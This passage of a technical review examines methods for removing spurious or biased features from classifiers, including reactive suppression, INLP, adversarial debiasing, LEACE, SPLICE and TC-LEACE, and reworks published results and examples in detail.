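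R-ClArC needs labels only to compute v and train the detector, and can then run on new, unlabelled photographs. GBA can't, because its condition depends on whether the discriminator was right.

### Skin images with and without reflections

The main test used ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes. Three artifacts occur in it naturally: band-aids appear with common moles, reflections with a harmless growth called benign keratosis, and ink from skin markers with both. Bareeva and colleagues trained three network architectures and measured accuracy on clean test images. They also made a "poisoned" test set by adding a reflection to every image.

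| Suppression | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, poisoned | VGG16, clean | VGG16, poisoned | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| Constant | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Class condition | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
| Artifact condition | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
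| Both conditions | 83.0% | 50.3% | 79.2% | 27.4% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

Constant suppression severely damaged performance on clean images, and the conditions prevented most of that damage. EfficientNet-B0 did even worse than its 51.5% accuracy suggests. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 8.5%. If that score is an average over the eight classes, a network would get the same score by giving every image the same label and being right 51.5% of the time.

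High clean accuracy alone is not enough to recommend a condition, however, because a correction that never ran would leave it unchanged. The class condition improved accuracy on the poisoned images by 9.4 points for ResNet18 and 7.8 for EfficientNet-B0. Adding the artifact condition reduced these gains to 0.2 and 5.1 points. ResNet18 did worse on these images with the artifact condition alone than with no correction.

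On VGG16, the model with the most room for improvement, the combined condition reached only 27.4%, compared with 56.8% for constant suppression. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions are sometimes inaccurate, so the correction does not run when it should. The detector seems to be the main cause, since the artifact condition alone gave almost the same result. In heat maps, the reflection's share of the total relevance fell from 46.3% to 21.1% with constant suppression, but only to 38.7% with both conditions.

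The detector had classified 93.4% of held-out examples correctly. But Bareeva and colleagues allowed up to five clean images for each one with a reflection, and if the held-out examples had that ratio, a detector that labeled every image clean would have scored 83%. The actual detector had also been trained on natural reflections, while the poisoned images contained pasted ones.

Constant suppression was not clearly the better choice even for VGG16. Giving every poisoned image the same label would score about 52%, only five points less than constant suppression. Constant suppression also had a lower F1 score than the class condition, 24.3% compared with 32.1%.

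### Birds with a green box

Bareeva and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated scenes in which researchers can control every object. One version has two species, which we can call A and B. The researchers put a green box in a third of the training images of species A and labelled those images B, so the networks learned that a box means B. The "box" columns show accuracy on test images with a box:

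| Suppression | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, box | VGG16, clean | VGG16, box | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 12.1% | 98.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| Constant | 40.1% | 100.0% | 59.9% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| Class condition | 40.1% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| Artifact condition | 97.6% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 3.0% | 99.4% | 3.0% |
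| Both conditions | 97.6% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 6.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 67 clean birds of species A, 100 clean birds of species B, and 33 birds of species A with a box. If that was the test set, constant suppression made ResNet18 label every bird A, which gives 40.1% accuracy on the clean birds (67 of 167), and made VGG16 label every bird B, which gives 59.9% (100 of 167).

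This casts doubt on the best result in the table, ResNet18's 97.0% accuracy on birds with boxes with the artifact condition. The correction pushes any bird towards A, and every bird with a box in this test belongs to A. Only a test that included birds of species B with boxes could show whether the network could again tell the species apart.

It also explains why the class condition left VGG16 at the uncorrected 27.3%. The condition worked, triggering the correction whenever the network predicted B, as it did for most birds with a box. But the correction pushed these birds towards B, so the predictions stayed the same. On EfficientNet-B0, no version classified more than 6.1% of the birds with boxes correctly.

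A second version of FunnyBirds has ten species and ten background objects that appear only with the first species. Suppressing all ten objects at once lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while using both conditions kept it at 93.3%. On EfficientNet-B0, clean accuracy with both conditions fell only from 86.6% to 83.4%, but accuracy on birds accompanied by the objects dropped from 97.0% to 1.5%. A condition protects images that do not need correcting, but not the valid features in images that do. In EfficientNet-B0, some artifact directions nearly coincided with the average features of a species, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.90.

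### Repeating the test on medical data

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared constant and reactive suppression on three kinds of medical image. For each kind, they added an artifact to some training images of one class: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view to images of melanomas, a timestamp to images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to X-rays of enlarged hearts. They tested VGG16 on clean images and on "biased" ones, where the artifact appeared in every class. They also tested RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the squared gradient of its output along v.

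| Correction | Skin, clean | Skin, biased | Digestive tract, clean | Digestive tract, biased | X-rays, clean | X-rays, biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 25% | 97% | 67% | 83% | 53% |
| Constant suppression | 42% | 58% | 78% | 88% | 77% | 78% |
| Reactive suppression | 84% | 59% | 97% | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| RR-ClArC | 82% | 64% | 96% | 95% | 83% | 82% |

These results favour the reactive approach more clearly than the original results did. Reactive suppression kept almost all of the accuracy on clean images and did at least as well as constant suppression on the biased ones. On the skin and digestive-tract images, the artifact's share of the heat maps was the same for both methods, which suggests that the condition rarely missed an affected image.

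Fine-tuning worked even better on the biased images and lost at most three points on the clean ones. Pahde and colleagues explain that editing a finished network can remove a bad strategy but does not let the network learn a better one. Reactive suppression is therefore most attractive when retraining is too expensive or the training data are unavailable.

Constant suppression does not always lower accuracy on inputs without the artifact. Pahde and colleagues also tested a network on heart recordings, where the artifact was static noise in one channel. Constant and reactive suppression both kept accuracy at 96% on clean recordings and reduced the false alarm rate for the affected diagnosis from 43% to 2% on noisy ones.

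### A cleaner direction in place of a condition

If collateral damage comes from overlap between the artifact and other features, another remedy is to find a direction for the artifact that overlaps less. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute the directions of many attributes together and penalise every pair that is not at right angles. With the directions as the rows of a matrix C, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of CCᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. A weight sets the strength of the penalty, since too strong a penalty produces directions that no longer match their attributes.

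One experiment used CelebA with hair colour as the class. A timestamp was added to 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The ordinary direction for the timestamp also picked up the box. Suppressing that direction in every image slightly improved accuracy on test images with timestamps but considerably lowered it on clean ones. Suppressing the adjusted direction gave good accuracy on both.

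This removes the need for a condition at test time, but it requires labels for the attributes to keep separate, 42 in this experiment. It also can't help if the network uses the same feature for the stripes of hurdles and zebras. In that case no choice of direction will separate them, and only a condition can distinguish the images where stripes are valid evidence.

### Scaling the suppression

Under a yes-or-no condition, even borderline inputs get either full suppression or none. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, instead vary the strength of suppression from image to image during training. They suppress the background's contribution to the class scores, not the features themselves.

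Luo and colleagues aim to make classifiers resist small pixel changes that an attacker designs to cause errors. This kind of adversarial training has no discriminator and is unrelated to adversarial debiasing. One approach instead changes pixels to raise the network's confidence in the correct class, then uses the resulting logits as a training target for the attacked image. Luo and colleagues found that these confidence-raising changes shift the network's attention towards the background, so their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the logits that the background produces on its own. But when they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell sharply for some classes and barely changed or even rose for others, which suggests that background can either help or mislead a classifier.

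The new method, HICAT, subtracts only part of the background's logits:

z* = z − w z_B, with w = (1 − g) / 2

Here z is the vector of logits for the whole image, z_B is the vector of logits for its background, and g is an estimate between −1 (the background misleads) and 1 (it helps). If the logit for "boat" is 5 for the whole image and 2 for the water alone, the target is 3 when g = −1, 4 when g = 0 and 5 when g = 1.

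On CIFAR-10, HICAT classified 54.56% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 53.10% for DHAT. Accuracy without an attack was 85.92%, compared with 83.95%. A separate comparison varied how the method sets g:

| Setting of g | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for every image | 52.99% | 83.51% |
| Average for the image's class | 53.73% | 84.62% |
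| Estimated for each image | 54.56% | 85.92% |

About half the improvement under attack comes from adjusting suppression to the class, and the rest comes from adjusting it to the image. These figures measure resistance to attack, not a bias gap, so they support graded suppression only indirectly.

The estimate g may also measure something other than whether the background helps. A small network learns to predict it from a score that compares p, the confidence in the correct class for the whole image, with p′, the confidence after noise replaces the object. The formula of Luo and colleagues simplifies to

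b = (p − p′) / (|p − p′| + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is therefore close to 1 whenever the object adds confidence and close to −1 whenever it reduces confidence, almost regardless of the amount. With p = 0.9, it is about 1 whether p′ is 0.1 or 0.8. A score of 1 shows that the object matters, but a useless background would produce it too. To find out whether the background helps, one would have to remove the background and keep the object, as Luo and colleagues did in their ImageNet analysis.

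Locating the background accurately helped about as much as scaling its suppression. HICAT finds the background with Grad-CAM heat maps by default. Replacing these with masks from SAM, a model that outlines objects, raised accuracy under attack from 54.56% to 56.10%, a gain slightly larger than HICAT's advantage over DHAT.

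## The case against using a bias predictor to locate bias

Most of the methods described so far use a bias predictor to find the features that carry the bias. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a predictor is unreliable for this purpose. Kurmi and colleagues had already observed that a discriminator uses class cues when these improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can rely on class features even when those features do not improve its accuracy.

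They define bias features as those that change when someone changes the bias attribute in the input. By their standard, a removal method may leave some bias behind, but it must not damage the class features.

### Perfect bias features are not enough

The central lemma concerns a linear discriminator that predicts a two-valued bias attribute. It makes four assumptions:

1. The encoder is fixed, and each of its features belongs either to the bias attribute or to the class, never to both.
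2. A linear rule that uses only the bias features predicts the bias attribute perfectly.
3. Among such rules, take the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training examples. On those nearest examples, called margin points, some linear rule that uses only the class features also predicts the bias attribute correctly.
4. Training finds the max-margin discriminator, the one with the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest example, whichever features it uses.

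Under these assumptions, the trained discriminator always gives some weight to the class features. The fourth assumption is less artificial than it looks, because if a linear rule can separate the data, training long enough with the common logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution.

The proof starts from the best rule that uses only the bias features b. Let u be its weights, scaled so that every margin point scores 1 on the correct side. Now mix in the class features c:

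score = α(u·b) + |u| √(1 − α²) (e·c)

Here e is a direction of length 1 in which the class features predict the bias attribute correctly on the margin points. The new weights have the same length as u, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. With α = 0.99, each margin point loses 0.01 from the first term, but the factor √(1 − α²) in the second is 0.14. As α approaches 1, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain. When α is close enough to 1, every margin point therefore scores above 1, and all other examples, which started above 1, stay there. The mixed rule has a larger margin, so a rule that ignores the class features cannot be the best one.

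The third assumption is easy to meet in skewed data. When bias-aligned examples greatly outnumber conflicting ones, the examples with the weakest bias signal will mostly be aligned, and on aligned examples the class predicts the bias attribute. However, the lemma guarantees only that the weight on the class features is not zero, and gives no bound on its size.

### A fair classifier made unfair

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a classifier that predicts a person's profession, where gender is the bias attribute. Suppose an encoder produces two features from a biography. The first is positive for engineers and negative for teachers, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. A classifier that uses only the first feature treats men and women alike.

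A discriminator that uses only the gender feature has a margin of 1, because the male engineers and female teachers in the table below lie at 1 and −1. The score 0.6 × profession + 0.8 × gender puts everyone in the training data at 2 or −2. This score is no more accurate, but it doubles the margin, so training moves the discriminator toward it.

Null-space projection then removes whatever the discriminator used. If w is the discriminator's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the new features are

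z′ = z − (w·z) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), the result is:

| Person | Features before | Discriminator's score | Features after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male engineer | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Male teacher | (−2, 4) | 2 | (−3.2, 2.4) |
| Female teacher | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Female engineer | (2, −4) | −2 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| New male engineer, not in the training data | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (−0.16, 0.12) |

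The projection makes a fair classifier depend on gender. The classifier still uses only the first feature, but that feature is now 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender. Before the projection, every engineer had a value of 2 for this feature. Afterwards, the female engineer has 3.2, the first male engineer has 0.8, and the classifier labels the new male engineer a teacher.

### Repeating the projection

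One projection often leaves the bias attribute predictable, so the usual method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a new discriminator and projects again. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo the mixing from the first, because a projection discards information and cannot be inverted.

They also prove that the features shrink with every round, as long as each new discriminator uses a direction that earlier ones did not and the features vary along it. Enough rounds can therefore erase all the features. In the example, suppose 95% of each gender have the profession typical of that gender in the data. After the first projection, the first feature averages 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, so a second discriminator can still guess gender from what remains. A second projection would leave nothing, because the example has only two features.

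In an extreme case, the discriminator uses only class features, so the first projection damages those features and leaves the bias features untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely.

### An adversary that cannot see the difference

A second theorem covers adversarial debiasing. It relies on the same lemma with the roles reversed, meaning that a max-margin classifier gives some weight to bias features even when the class features predict the class perfectly.

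The fixed encoder's features now pass through a trainable linear layer, whose output goes to both the classifier and the discriminator. The layer learns to help the classifier and, through gradient reversal, to hinder the discriminator. In the proof, the layer's output is a single number. An ideal layer would output only the profession feature, so for a male engineer with a profession feature of 1 and a gender feature of 2, it would output 1. A layer that gives profession a weight of 0.96 and gender a weight of 0.28 would output 1.52.

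Both layers identify the profession of everyone in the training data, so their outputs always have the same sign. The discriminator multiplies a layer's output by a weight and takes the sign, so its predictions are the same for both layers. Its accuracy therefore does not show that the second layer has kept gender. The classifier, however, can get a larger margin from the second layer.

Under further assumptions, the mixed layer also does better on the full adversarial objective, so training moves away from the ideal layer even if it starts there. One assumption is that class and bias labels agree on the ideal classifier's margin points. Another is that the bias features predict the class more strongly on those points than they predict the bias attribute on the discriminator's margin points.

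The discriminator in this theorem is very weak, since it takes one number as input and can only check whether that number is positive. A discriminator with an adjustable threshold or more input features might detect the difference, so the theorem doesn't show that every discriminator would fail.

### Starting from a classifier that ignores the bias

To test removal methods in practice, Kumar and colleagues first train a classifier only on examples that share one value of the bias attribute, such as sentences without negation words, so that it doesn't use the attribute. A sound removal method should leave this classifier unchanged.

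They then apply INLP, training its discriminators on data with different shares of bias-aligned examples. At 50%, class and bias attribute are unrelated. The classifier itself stays frozen, so any change in its accuracy comes from the projections:

| Dataset | Class to predict | Bias attribute | Accuracy after many projections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | negation words | random guessing whenever the aligned share exceeds 50% |
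| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions another user | author's gender | below 60% whenever the aligned share exceeds 50% |
| Twitter-AAE | positive or negative sentiment | author's race | below 60% whenever the aligned share exceeds 50% |
| Synthetic-Text | whether a sentence contains number words | sentence length | random guessing at every aligned share |

All four tasks have two classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy fell sooner when the skew was stronger. Retraining the classifier after every projection did not prevent the decline.

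The discriminator's accuracy suggests why this happened. A discriminator given the features of a MultiNLI classifier that ignored negation scored about 50% when class and negation were unrelated. Its accuracy rose with the share of examples in which the two aligned. It was detecting contradiction instead of negation, so the projections removed information about contradiction.

Contrary to one theoretical prediction, the features shrank but did not reach zero on the real datasets. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the encoders also contained features unrelated to the bias attribute, which the projections did not change.

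Users of INLP can stop when the classifier's accuracy starts to fall, but that can be too late to prevent mixing. On Synthetic-Text, researchers can change a sentence's length without changing whether it contains number words. With 80% aligned examples, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, although the original classifier had not used length.

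These results also affect a method called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove an attribute from a network's features and take a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network used it. Here, accuracy dropped for classifiers that had never used the attribute.

### Adversarial training in practice

For the adversarial tests, Kumar and colleagues use a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with that of a classifier trained not to use the bias. If the first classifier is 60% accurate and the second is 80% accurate, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate.

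On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. On Synthetic-Text, where ordinary training gave a score of zero, adversarial training gave a positive one. None of the adversarial weights tested, from 0.00001 to 2, brought the score to zero on the real datasets.

The discriminator's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about the share of bias-aligned examples in the data. Perfect removal of the bias would give the same accuracy, because a discriminator that can use only the class is right on every aligned example. Partial removal would too, so the discriminator's accuracy cannot be used to tell whether the bias was fully removed.

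Kumar and colleagues also applied adversarial training to classifiers that had first learned from balanced data and did not use the bias. On both MultiNLI and Synthetic-Text, the classifiers began to use it. The adversary failed to prevent this, but it may not have caused all of it, because the classifier keeps learning during adversarial training and would tend to pick up the shortcut from skewed data anyway. A comparison with classifiers that continued ordinary training on the same data would have separated the two effects.

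### How far the critique extends

The proofs assume a fixed encoder, while adversarial debiasing normally trains the encoder too. The adversarial experiments on real text relax this assumption by training the encoder, classifier and discriminator together. The theory also assumes features that cleanly separate bias from class. This assumption was meant to favour the removal methods, but it means the theory doesn't show how much damage to expect when individual features mix the two.

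Kumar and colleagues tested only two removal methods, both on text. They conjecture that any other method based on a bias predictor will fail in similar ways. They did not test GBA, so it is unclear whether the conjecture applies to GBA's premises.

Critics suggest two alternatives, which are adding pairs of training examples that differ only in the bias attribute, or placing fairness requirements on the predictions instead of the features. The first option depends on the pairs covering every way the attribute shows up in the data.

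### Erasure without a trained predictor

One response is to avoid training a predictor. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead uses averages and covariances to calculate directly what to remove. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore groups LEACE with covariance-based methods and INLP with predictive ones.

LEACE rests on an exact result. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at the bias attribute, under any convex loss, if and only if the features have the same average for every value of that attribute. Such features "linearly guard" the attribute. The method achieves this in three steps:

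1. It rescales and rotates the features so that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another.
2. It removes the directions in which the group averages differ.
3. It reverses the rescaling and rotation.

LEACE changes the features less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear transformation that equalises the class averages. Belrose and colleagues, who developed it, cite the critique of INLP and compare the two methods at erasing grammatical word classes, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left nothing that a linear predictor could use, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left some of the information.

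They also predicted professions from biographies, with gender as the attribute to erase. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often their profession was predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the features with gender erased, the gap rose to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%.

The lemma doesn't apply to LEACE, which trains no discriminator, but LEACE still mixes gender with profession. In the example of the engineers and teachers, with 80% of each gender in the profession typical of that gender, the men's features average (1.2, 1.6) and the women's (−1.2, −1.6). Because the two features here have equal variance and no correlation, LEACE removes the direction (0.6, 0.8), as the slanted discriminator did. Men and women then both average (0, 0), so no linear model can predict gender across the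 whole dataset. But the original averages differed partly because more of the men are engineers, and LEACE removes that part of the difference too, so the fair classifier becomes unfair in the same way as before.

### Preserving the link to the class

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, also equalises the group averages, but it keeps the covariance between the features and the class label exactly as it was. If P is the transformation, the two conditions are

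P Cov(z, bias) = 0 and P Cov(z, class) = Cov(z, class)

SPLICE can improve on LEACE, but Holstege and colleagues prove that it makes no difference if one retrains the final layer afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because both methods discard the same directions, and the retrained layer can compensate for any difference in how they transform the rest.

When the layer was retrained with regularisation, SPLICE had better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE as the link between class and bias attribute grew stronger. The tests used biographies, with gender as the bias attribute, and toxic comments, with language as the bias attribute.

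The difference is also clear when nobody retrains the final layer. In one test, the language model Llama 2 7B completed sentences about professions with "he" or "she". The researchers wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as a waitress being a woman. Each profession had a score for both kinds of association with men. The figures show how many times the odds of "he" multiply when a score rises by one unit:

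| | Stereotype score | Factual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLICE and LEACE both nearly removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE increased the factual influence by about half. On Llama 3 8B, however, the factual figure fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE and to 7.68 with LEACE, where 1 would mean no influence. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLICE should do better, and it sometimes fails when applied to a network's middle layers.

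### Erasing within each class

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why neither method can avoid the mixing. The covariance between the features and gender is the sum of two parts:

Cov(z, gender) = average covariance within each profession + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of engineers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average features of engineers and teachers, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of men in the two professions. LEACE and SPLICE make the total zero. If engineers and teachers still have different average features and different shares of men, the second part is not zero. The first part must then cancel it, so men and women within a profession must differ in their average features. In the example, the two parts for the first feature are −0.384 and 0.384 after LEACE.

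Whenever class and bias attribute are linked and the features keep a linear class signal, the bias attribute cannot be linearly erased both across the whole dataset and within each class. Reimers and colleagues described the same conflict for adversarial training. TC-LEACE, a similar response by He and colleagues, removes only the directions in which the bias groups differ within a class. Fitting it requires class and bias labels, but it then applies the same transformation to every input and needs no labels at test time.

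In the example, men and women of the same profession differ only in the gender feature, so TC-LEACE removes that and nothing else. The fair classifier would then receive these values:

| Person | No erasure | LEACE | SPLICE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male engineer | 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Female engineer | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Male teacher | −2 | −3.2 | −5 | −2 |
| Female teacher | −2 | −0.8 | −1.25 | −2 |
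| New male engineer | 2 | −0.16 | −0.25 | 2 |

SPLICE restores the average difference between engineers and teachers, but only by stretching the LEACE values. Only TC-LEACE leaves the fair classifier unchanged. It works perfectly in this example because one feature contains all the gender information and nothing about profession, which is rare in real encoders.

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays. The class was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for features from an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

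| What is predicted, and how | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, best predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The linear predictor's score fell by 0.176 with LEACE but only 0.042 with TC-LEACE. The small neural network lost little with either, so LEACE had made much of the class information inaccessible to linear predictors without destroying it. Neither method protects against nonlinear predictors, so information about the bias also remained. The last row shows that with both methods, a predictor could still detect the tube fairly well among patients with the same diagnosis.

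On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depended on how strongly the two attributes were linked. He and colleagues looked at the part of the linear predictor's loss that came from comparing people with different values of the bias attribute. In the most strongly linked third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused. In the middle third, the two methods were about equal, and in the weakest third TC-LEACE did very slightly worse. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

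Strong links also cause difficulty because they leave few examples of the rare combinations. In the X-ray study, TC-LEACE had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung from which to estimate a direction among 768 features. He et al. suggest that this is why a linear predictor detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE among patients without a collapsed lung.

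## Does the mask condition explain the gain?

The most direct evidence about GBA's mask condition is an ablation by Kurmi and colleagues on CIFAR-10S. It compares full GBA with GBA-n, which masks the features behind every prediction, and GBA-c, which masks them only after a correct prediction.

| Training | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Mean accuracy | Bias gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
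| Ordinary | 94.75% | 82.30% | 88.43% | 12.45 points |
| Adversarial, no mask | 86.98% | 86.61% | 86.80% | 0.37 points |
| GBA-n | 92.05% | 90.60% | 91.32% | 1.45 points |
| GBA-c | 90.69% | 90.06% | 90.37% | 0.63 points |
| Full GBA | 92.05% | 91.95% | 92.00% | 0.10 points |

The last row uses the figures from the ablation. The paper's main results swap the aligned and conflicting figures for full GBA, so it is unclear which is higher, but the difference is tiny.

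### Most of the accuracy gain comes without the condition

Adding full GBA to adversarial training raises mean accuracy by 5.20 points. Naive masking, which applies the mask whether or not the discriminator was right, raises it by 4.52 points, or 87% of the full gain. The mask condition adds only the remaining 0.68 points.

The mask condition matters more for the bias gap. Naive masking widens the gap from 0.37 points to 1.45, while full GBA narrows it to 0.10. Accuracy on aligned images is the same with both kinds of mask, so the whole difference comes from the conflicting images, where full GBA scores 1.35 points higher. That would be 135 of the 10,000 conflicting images in the test set that Wang and colleagues built.

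Naive masking (GBA-n) removes most of the bias that ordinary training leaves. The gap after ordinary training is more than eight times as large as the gap with GBA-n. Naive masking still leaves more bias than adversarial training without a mask, and Kurmi and colleagues write that its accuracy curves show a "highly biased trend" compared with full GBA.

They also describe a "systematic improvement in bias and accuracy" as they add the components of GBA, but mean accuracy falls by 0.95 points from GBA-n to GBA-c. It falls by 1.36 points on aligned images and 0.54 on conflicting ones, so the gap between the two shrinks only because accuracy drops more on the aligned images.

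Kurmi and colleagues cite the smaller gap as support for their view that the discriminator's wrong predictions come from class features. If they were right, GBA-c should recognise animals at least as well as GBA-n, because when the discriminator is wrong, GBA-c gives the classifier everything GBA-n does plus the class features that GBA-n hides. The change from GBA-c to full GBA fits their account better, since accuracy rises by 1.36 points on aligned images and 1.89 points on conflicting ones.

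### Variation between training runs

The ablation has no error bars, so some of these differences could be due to chance. In the main results, which do have error bars, the gap is 0.10 ± 0.31 points for full GBA and 0.37 ± 0.80 for adversarial training. These ranges overlap heavily, so the evidence does not show that GBA reduces the gap below what adversarial training achieves. The gain in mean accuracy is much clearer, at 92.00 ± 0.15% against 86.80 ± 0.40%.

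Kurmi and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged or whether the error bars are standard deviations. The error bars on the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy match, to within 0.01 points, the square root of the sum of the two accuracies' squared errors. That formula assumes the two accuracies vary independently. If networks that rely more on colour do better on aligned images and worse on conflicting ones, the gap varies more than the formula gives.

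*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, gives a rule for judging such differences. Two single-run results must differ by more than 2.77 times the standard deviation between runs before the difference exceeds the variation due to random seeds. We can apply this to the ablation by treating the published error bars as standard deviations and each ablation figure as a single run:

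| Comparison | Difference in gap | Difference in mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GBA-n and full GBA | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| GBA-n and GBA-c | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GBA-c and full GBA | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Threshold with the spread of full GBA | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Threshold with the spread of adversarial training | 2.22 | 1.11 |

If the reduced versions vary as little across seeds as full GBA does, the condition's effects on both gap and accuracy are probably real. If they vary as much as adversarial training does, only the accuracy difference between GBA-c and full GBA is probably real. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* warns against borrowing a spread from another method in this way, because the number of seeds needed changed by more than a factor of two between two settings of the same study.

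There is direct evidence that the results of adversarial training vary a lot between runs on CIFAR-10S. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained a network with gradient reversal 16 times, using the same data, settings and random seed. The networks still differed because of software details such as parallel computation. One of their measures compares how often the network recognises each class in colour and in greyscale, then averages over the classes. Across the 16 runs, it had a standard deviation of 2.0 points and a range of 7.2 points. The bias gap may vary less, because opposite differences in two classes can cancel.

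Qian and colleagues also show that comparing single runs can reverse a conclusion. They measured bias amplification, which is how unevenly the predictions of each class split between colour and greyscale images. It averaged 8.7% with gradient reversal and 7.4% with ordinary training. But one run with gradient reversal scored 6.1% and one ordinary run scored 7.8%, so a researcher with only those two runs would have concluded that gradient reversal reduces bias. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes similar doubts about debiasing methods for language models, raised after researchers compared 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds.

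Kurmi and colleagues report a rank-based significance test, in which two methods differ significantly if their average ranks differ by more than 1.048. They conclude that full GBA differs significantly from ordinary and adversarial training. They plot the same test for the three versions of GBA but make no claim about the result in the text.

The threshold implies that the three methods were ranked on ten cases. For three methods and N cases, the usual formula at the 5% level is 2.343 × √(2/N), which gives 1.048 when N is 10. The cases could be ten training runs or the ten classes of CIFAR-10S. If they were the classes, the test is little evidence that a new training run would give the same ranking.

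### What naive masking leaves in

With two bias attributes, full GBA masks the features that support the true attribute even when the discriminator is wrong. The following derivation, which is not in the GBA paper, shows why naive masking instead masks the features that support the other attribute after a wrong prediction.

Suppose the discriminator is linear and its two logits have opposite weights, so the "colour" logit is s = w·f and the "greyscale" logit is −s, where f is the vector of non-negative features. Let t be the image's true label and p the discriminator's prediction, each +1 for colour and −1 for greyscale.

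1. The top logit is p × s, so its gradient with respect to feature i is p × wᵢ.
2. Full GBA multiplies this by its indicator, which equals p × t. The result is t × wᵢ, because p² is always 1, so the prediction drops out.
3. GBA-n skips the indicator and masks a feature when p × wᵢ is positive. After a wrong prediction p = −t, so it masks the features that oppose the true attribute and keeps those that support it.

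The earlier four-feature example shows how large the effect can be. The features are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and the weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6), so s is 0.45 and the discriminator predicts "colour". Suppose the photograph is in fact greyscale:

| Mask | Features the classifier receives | Value of s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.45, weakly "colour" |
| GBA-n | (0, 1.0, 0, 1.5) | −1.2, clearly "greyscale" |
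| Full GBA | (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1.65, clearly "colour" |

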